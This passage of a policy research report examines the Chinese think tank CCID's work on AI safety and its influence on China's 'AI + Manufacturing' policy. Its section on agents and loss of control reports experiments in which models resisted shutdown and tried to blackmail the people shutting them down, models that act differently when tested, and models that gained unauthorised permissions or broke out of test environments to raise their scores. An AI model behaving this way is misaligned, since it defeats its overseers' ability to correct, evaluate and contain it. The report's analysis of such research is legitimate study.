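CCID's incentives suggest that it stands to gain, but there is no evidence that this shaped the recommendation. Certification is also a common proposal. In September 2026 Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). The spot checks matter because a certifier that depends on companies' fees has a reason to be lenient. CCID's proposal relies on the certifiers' independence and on public scrutiny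 of their results.

### What the authors did not test

The study is desk research, with no experiments, methods section or list of references. The lack of references does little harm to its accounts of backdoors and adversarial attacks, which match well-known research. It matters more for the claim that some phones switch the accessibility permission on and off by themselves, because readers cannot tell how many phones do this or whether the claim comes from direct observation.

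The report would have benefited from a small experiment in which CCID's testers gave ten phone assistants the same tasks and recorded which permissions they used and what data left the phone. Officials could also have used the results to decide which of the nine risks to deal with first.

The institute has gathered its own evidence on other occasions. For the ethics slides, it consulted more than ten companies, including Huawei, Tencent and JD. According to 赛迪研究院, the companies asked for rules that depend on how a company uses AI, clearer definitions and better coordination between regulations. Their views are useful, but companies have a stake in how they are regulated, and the slides mention no similar consultation with users.

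### Agents and loss of control

The phone assistant is an agent, so CCID's policy researchers do write about agents. But in the October study, the danger comes from attackers, greedy companies and poor design. The study does not cover an assistant that breaks a rule on its own initiative to finish its task.

CAICT's report of January 2026 does cover models that resist being shut down. It describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, even after an instruction to allow it. In 84 per cent of runs of another test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail people who were about to shut it down. The experimenters designed these situations to provoke bad behavior, so the figures don't show how often it happens in everyday use. CAICT also discusses models that behave better when they detect a test, and recommends using decoy tasks and monitoring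 models' reasoning to catch them.

CAICT took this evidence from other researchers' experiments. Its own safety benchmark of April 2024 had included an "appeal for power" category, but its update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding notes in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. CAICT therefore discusses a wider range of risks than CCID's October study, but its lead is smaller in what it has measured itself. It also covers on-device models only in a short passage about cars, while CCID's study spends thirty pages on them.

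*人工智能安全治理框架3.0* (September 2026), the national framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee (全国网络安全标准化技术委员会), goes further still. It includes preventing loss of control among its five principles and has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. It warns that a model may acquire permissions without authorisation, deceive its testers or refuse instructions, and mentions models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores.

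The framework came out eleven months after CCID's study and after the break-in at Hugging Face, so more evidence was available when it was written. But the Claude result was public by June 2025 and was relevant to phones. The small model on a phone may be too weak for elaborate deception, but the assistant passes its hardest tasks to a stronger model in the cloud, which can act through the accessibility permission.

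CCID does address loss of control in its ethics slides, which list it as one of five kinds of risk and define it as AI whose behavior goes beyond what humans intended, understand or can control. The category covers both people losing the ability to control AI and people relying on it too much to think for themselves. The slides propose only general remedies, such as new laws and stronger supervision.

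In July 2025 a CCID representative also joined CAICT, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory in presenting voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies. These include research on frontier risks, but CAICT's account shows that the text is about people misusing AI in dangerous fields and does not mention models that escape control. The former vice minister Wang Jiangping spoke about the risks of more capable AI at CCID's forum in April 2026, but as a guest. CCID's unpublished reports to officials may contain more about such risks.

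There is no public sign that CCID helped write the framework. The official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the national internet regulator, and mentions other research institutes and companies without naming them. CCID could be one of those institutes. The framework recommends sandboxes, as CCID's report had, but regulators in other countries had used them for years, so the idea may not have come from CCID.

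## How far CCID shaped policy on AI in manufacturing

CCID is more likely to have shaped policy on AI in factories than to have shaped the national safety framework, because its parent ministry, MIIT, leads on manufacturing. In January 2026, MIIT and seven other government bodies published a long policy on AI in manufacturing. CCID had been advising the ministry about AI in industry since at least 2023, so its influence is most likely to be visible in this policy.

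### The "AI + Manufacturing" opinions

MIIT and seven other bodies, including the internet regulator, the planning commission and the commerce ministry, completed the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) on 25 December 2025. MIIT posted the text on 7 January 2026. "Opinions" (意见) are Chinese policy documents that set goals and assign tasks to officials. This document applies the State Council's AI Plus policy of August 2025 to manufacturing.

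By 2027 the ministries want three to five general-purpose large models to be deeply used in manufacturing, along with 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 typical applications for others to copy. They also plan to select 1,000 companies as benchmarks. They promise support for training chips, on-device chips and fast links between chips, and they encourage local governments to give companies "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers". One appendix covers industries from steel to software. In the other, a manual for companies, the ministries advise starting with better prompts and with models that look up facts in a database, and only then trying to retrain a model.

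The text devotes a lot of space to agents, and CSET, which translated it, identified this emphasis as its most notable feature. The ministries want to build agents into machine tools and industrial robots so that the machines can analyse a situation and act with less human direction. They support app stores for agents and common protocols that let agents work together. They also plan to explore ways to register agents, verify their identity and control their access. The appendix on industries describes agents helping to run steelworks, design furniture and test software.

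The target of 1,000 agents may have been a late addition. A Chinese copy of the opinions, posted on the financial news site Cailianshe the day they were published, has the other numerical targets but not this one, and its passage on computing platforms differs slightly. This copy could be an earlier draft.

### Staff work for the advisory committee

CCID handles the daily work of the State Strategic Advisory Committee for Building China into a Manufacturing Superpower. The government created the committee in August 2015 to advise on Made in China 2025, the ten-year plan to upgrade Chinese industry. A vice premier led it, according to CSET's note on the committee's *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025*. Judging by the roadmap, the committee has worked on individual technologies as well as general strategy.

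The committee's leaders have spoken in favour of AI in factories at CCID's events. At the CCID Forum in April 2024, its head, Zhou Ji, called the use of AI in new industrialization the technical route to becoming a manufacturing power, according to 齐, 吴 and 卢 (2024) in *2024赛迪论坛*. Su Bo, a deputy head of the committee who also chairs CCID's academic committee, wanted the fusion of AI and manufacturing to be the main theme of the next ten years, according to 陈. He said this at the 2026 forum, but the opinions had come out three months earlier.

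The staff of such a committee could have real influence by choosing which experts it hears, preparing its papers and writing first drafts. No public document shows CCID doing any of this on AI. CCID's researchers could also have got the ideas from Zhou and Su.

### Research and drafting for the ministry

The evidence is better for CCID's direct work for MIIT. In 2023 its AI laboratory wrote a report on how general-purpose AI could advance new industrialization. The report "supported the drafting of relevant policy documents", according to the 赛迪研究院 magazine. The laboratory also studied AI in the car, defence and chip industries and made policy proposals. The magazine does not name the documents or quote a passage that came from CCID. The opinions followed two years later, so the report may have contributed to other documents instead.

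CCID's researchers kept working on the subject. In 2024 they took on several of MIIT's major research projects, and on 1 April 2025 CCID presented a study of AI and new industrialization. CCID doesn't specify whether the ministry ordered this study or CCID chose the topic itself.

CCID's AI staff also knew officials in MIIT's science and technology department, which probably led the drafting of the opinions. The opinions appear in the department's section of MIIT's website. In 2021 the department sent CCID's testing centre a letter of thanks for helping it review and accept AI projects, according to the centre's 赛迪研究院 brochure. The centre has also helped MIIT assess cities' AI pilot zones. An official from the department's high-technology division attended a meeting of the AI laboratory's academic committee in December 2023.

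CCID's papers also reach other ministries. In August 2025 CCID Think Tank translated an American report on China's manufacturing innovation centres, hoping it would be useful to Chinese government departments. The briefing from 赛迪研究院 (CCID Research Institute) is on a server of the commerce ministry, one of the eight bodies that issued the opinions four months later. The opinions included a plan for a national manufacturing innovation centre for AI, but this is weak evidence of CCID's influence because the American report describes a programme China already had.

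None of this shows that a CCID researcher helped draft the opinions. CCID does not appear in the main text or the appendix on industries, and no public list of drafters is known. Chinese ministries often publish commentaries by outside experts alongside a new policy, which can reveal who was involved, but no official commentary on the opinions by a CCID researcher is known.

### Forums, articles and advice to provinces

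CCID helps to publicise policy on AI in industry. At its forum in April 2025, the former vice minister Wang Jiangping urged companies to use AI on their hardest problems, such as furnaces and chemical reactors whose inner workings engineers do not fully understand. He ended by calling on industry to carry out all the tasks of the "AI + manufacturing" action. This was just over nine months before MIIT published the opinions, so the name and some kind of programme already existed.

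CCID's companies and newspaper address the same readers. In early 2025 a consultant at CCID Consulting wrote about large models and digital twins (virtual copies of machines) in factories for a 赛迪研究院 magazine. In January 2026 China Electronics News (中国电子报) printed *深化AI与工业互联网融合应用 一体推进新型工业化*, which explains a related MIIT plan on AI and the industrial internet. The article is written from the ministry's point of view ("we researched and issued"), so the newspaper was passing on the government's case. Such articles can affect how companies understand a policy, but not its content, because they appear after it has been decided.

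CCID's advice to provinces could matter more, because the ministries left local governments to write their own measures. The Jiangsu government's *CCID (Jiangsu) Advanced Manufacturing Research Center Launched* (2026) reports that CCID and the province's industry department agreed in July 2026 to set up a research centre to support the province's decisions. The governor attended the signing. Jiangsu is one of China's largest manufacturing provinces, and CCID may well help decide which factories get support there. However, the announcement is about advanced manufacturing in general, and the centre is too new to have shown results.

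### Testing AI systems

CCID's software testing centre houses an MIIT key laboratory for AI applications and the evaluation of intelligent systems (人工智能场景化应用与智能系统测评工业和信息化部重点实验室). In 2023, the laboratory's academic committee had 67 members from 53 organisations, including universities, banks, an oilfield and a textile company. The committee therefore puts CCID in contact with many of the firms the opinions are meant to help.

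In 2023 the laboratory wrote a standard for evaluating large language models. It covers general ability, ability in particular industries and *anquan*, with more than 50 items and test data for each. The laboratory used it to evaluate nine models, including Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark. It also tested the question-answering systems of seven government websites on more than 20 measures, such as whether they understood a question and answered it accurately.

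CCID released an analysis of the nine models at the 2023 World Computing Conference, but its magazine gives no scores, ranking or sample questions, so readers can't tell from it which model did best or how hard the test was. The testing centre's undated brochure advertises tests of AI chips and models but also gives no results.

The laboratory also had ties to a company it tested. In December 2023 it certified iFlytek as a supplier of its core equipment, and iFlytek agreed a strategic partnership with CCID. CCID was using Spark and Ernie Bot in an assistant for its researchers, built on more than 12,000 of its reports. There is no sign that these ties affected the evaluation, but they are a good reason to publish the scores.

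Testing could influence policy by showing officials what models can do in a factory, but no document shows that the laboratory's results influenced the opinions in this way. It is easier to see how the opinions affect CCID's business. The ministries want regular rankings of large models, which the laboratory could produce. They also advise companies to measure their progress against national standards, including a maturity model for smart manufacturing. CCID's testing centre helped write the companion standard on how to carry out that assessment and was in the first group of organisations approved as assessors. This is probably CCID's clearest documented link to the content of the policy, but it concerns how officials and companies measure a factory, and the standards date from 2020.

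### Similar wording and the order of events

The opinions resemble CCID's published advice in several places. The closest match is the study of April 2025, which recommended a foundation of computing power, algorithms and data, then the use of AI in industries and products, then supporting policies. The opinions follow a similar order, from computing power, models and data to industries, then products, and finally supporting policies. CCID presented the study almost nine months before the ministries completed the opinions.

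But MIIT had used most of this scheme before CCID did. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*, a June 2024 plan for AI standards, puts computing power, algorithms and data at the base of the AI industry and has separate parts for products and for manufacturing. It divides manufacturing into the same five stages as the opinions: research and design, pilot testing, production, marketing and management. It also lists agents as a key technology, whereas CCID's summary of its 2025 study does not mention them. CCID may have helped with the 2024 plan as well, but that would need separate evidence.

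The order of the main documents is as follows.

| Date | Document | What it has in common with the opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | CCID laboratory's report | AI for new industrialization |
| June 2024 | MIIT's plan for AI standards | Agents, five stages of manufacturing |
| 1 April 2025 | CCID's study of AI in industry | Order of the main topics |
| 11 August 2025 | Shanghai's "AI + manufacturing" plan | Name, targets for models and applications |
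| 20 October 2025 | CCID's study of on-device models | Security testing of devices |
| 25 December 2025 | The opinions, completed | |
| Late December 2025 | CCID's AI outlook for 2026 | Chips, fast links, software |
| 30 December 2025 | Chongqing's "AI + manufacturing" plan | Whole phrases |
| 7 January 2026 | The opinions, published | |

On chips and software, the outlook came too late to be a source for the opinions. MIIT's plan from eighteen months earlier contained every part of the outlook's "CUDA-like" software base. CCID's AI industry group may have been repeating what the ministry already wanted.

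CCID's advice on data is just as hard to trace into policy. Its research for 2022 included a study of data markets, which its president presented in *2022年重大软科学研究课题成果发布*. By 2025 almost everyone in the field, including Wang at the CCID Forum, was asking for better industrial datasets.

CCID may also have influenced policy on the industrial uses of AI. In 2023 its laboratory tested large models on "all-in-one machines", servers that come with a model already installed, from iFlytek and Huawei. The ministries now promote these machines. CCID's trial could have given officials confidence in them, but the companies that sell them also had reason to recommend them. Similarly, the opinions advise most companies to rent computing power from the cloud before they buy their own. The testing centre did research for MIIT's 2022 guide to using the cloud, and CCID staff have supported the cloud for years,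 but so have Alibaba and its competitors.

The ministries called for technology to evaluate the security of smart devices two months after CCID's policy institute proposed certification for on-device models. They also want to reduce hallucination, which is not among the nine risks the institute listed, so that list was not their only source.

Two city plans show that shared wording can prove little. 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市加快推动“AI+制造”发展的实施方案* (2025) already had targets for 10 benchmark models and 100 demonstration applications within three years. Chongqing's industry commission dated its plan eight days before MIIT published the opinions, yet the two texts share phrases and have a nearly identical line about all-in-one machines, edge servers and industrial cloud computing. Chongqing's officials had probably seen a draft of the opinions, unless both texts were based on an older one.

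When a CCID article matches a later policy, CCID may have proposed the idea. But its staff are close to the ministry, so they may instead have been helping with a draft that already contained the idea, or have picked it up from officials. Publication dates cannot distinguish these cases, because drafts circulate before anything appears in public. A dated internal CCID report, together with a policy draft that officials changed after reading the report, would be much stronger evidence of CCID's influence.

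### CCID's standing in studies of AI safety

Foreign researchers who study China's AI safety institutions rate CCID well below CAICT. In February 2025 a group of Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they presented as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls CCID the association's "most surprising participant" and a small player in international discussions of AI policy, but credits CAICT with substantial work on safety evaluations. It suggests that CCID may be there to provide support services, or to speak for industrial development among members who worry more about safety.

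Singer and his co-authors also see little connection between CCID and AI specifically. That judgment is too harsh, given the laboratory and the studies of AI in industry, but it suggests that CCID's AI work is not well known abroad.

*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, which seems to date from late 2024, surveys Chinese bodies that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes. It lists CAICT among the most promising partners for foreign governments and marks it as active in technical research, standards and international cooperation. It does not list CCID as a potential counterpart. CAICT also has an MIIT key laboratory for evaluating AI, so CCID's laboratory does not make CCID unusual even within the ministry.

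Both studies are about safety and international contacts. An institute could be little known in those fields and still influence the officials who write manufacturing policy, so CCID's low standing there is weak evidence of how much it shaped the opinions.

### Adoption since the policy began

MIIT's December 2026 figure for AI use among major manufacturers, more than 30 per cent, is the same threshold the minister had given for the end of 2025, so it is unclear how much adoption has grown under the policy. Xinhua's report gives no baseline and does not define use, which could range from a chatbot in the sales office to an agent that runs a production line.

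Progress towards the 2027 targets is also hard to judge. The National Data Administration, one of the eight issuers, has guided 106 industry consortia in building high-quality datasets, but Xinhua's report does not show how many datasets they have finished or how many are for manufacturing. The report also does not give the number of industrial agents.

Even an exact figure for the rise in adoption would not measure CCID's effect, because models became cheaper and better during the year and companies had their own reasons to use them. Crediting CCID with part of the rise would require evidence that the policy caused that part and that the policy would have been different without CCID.
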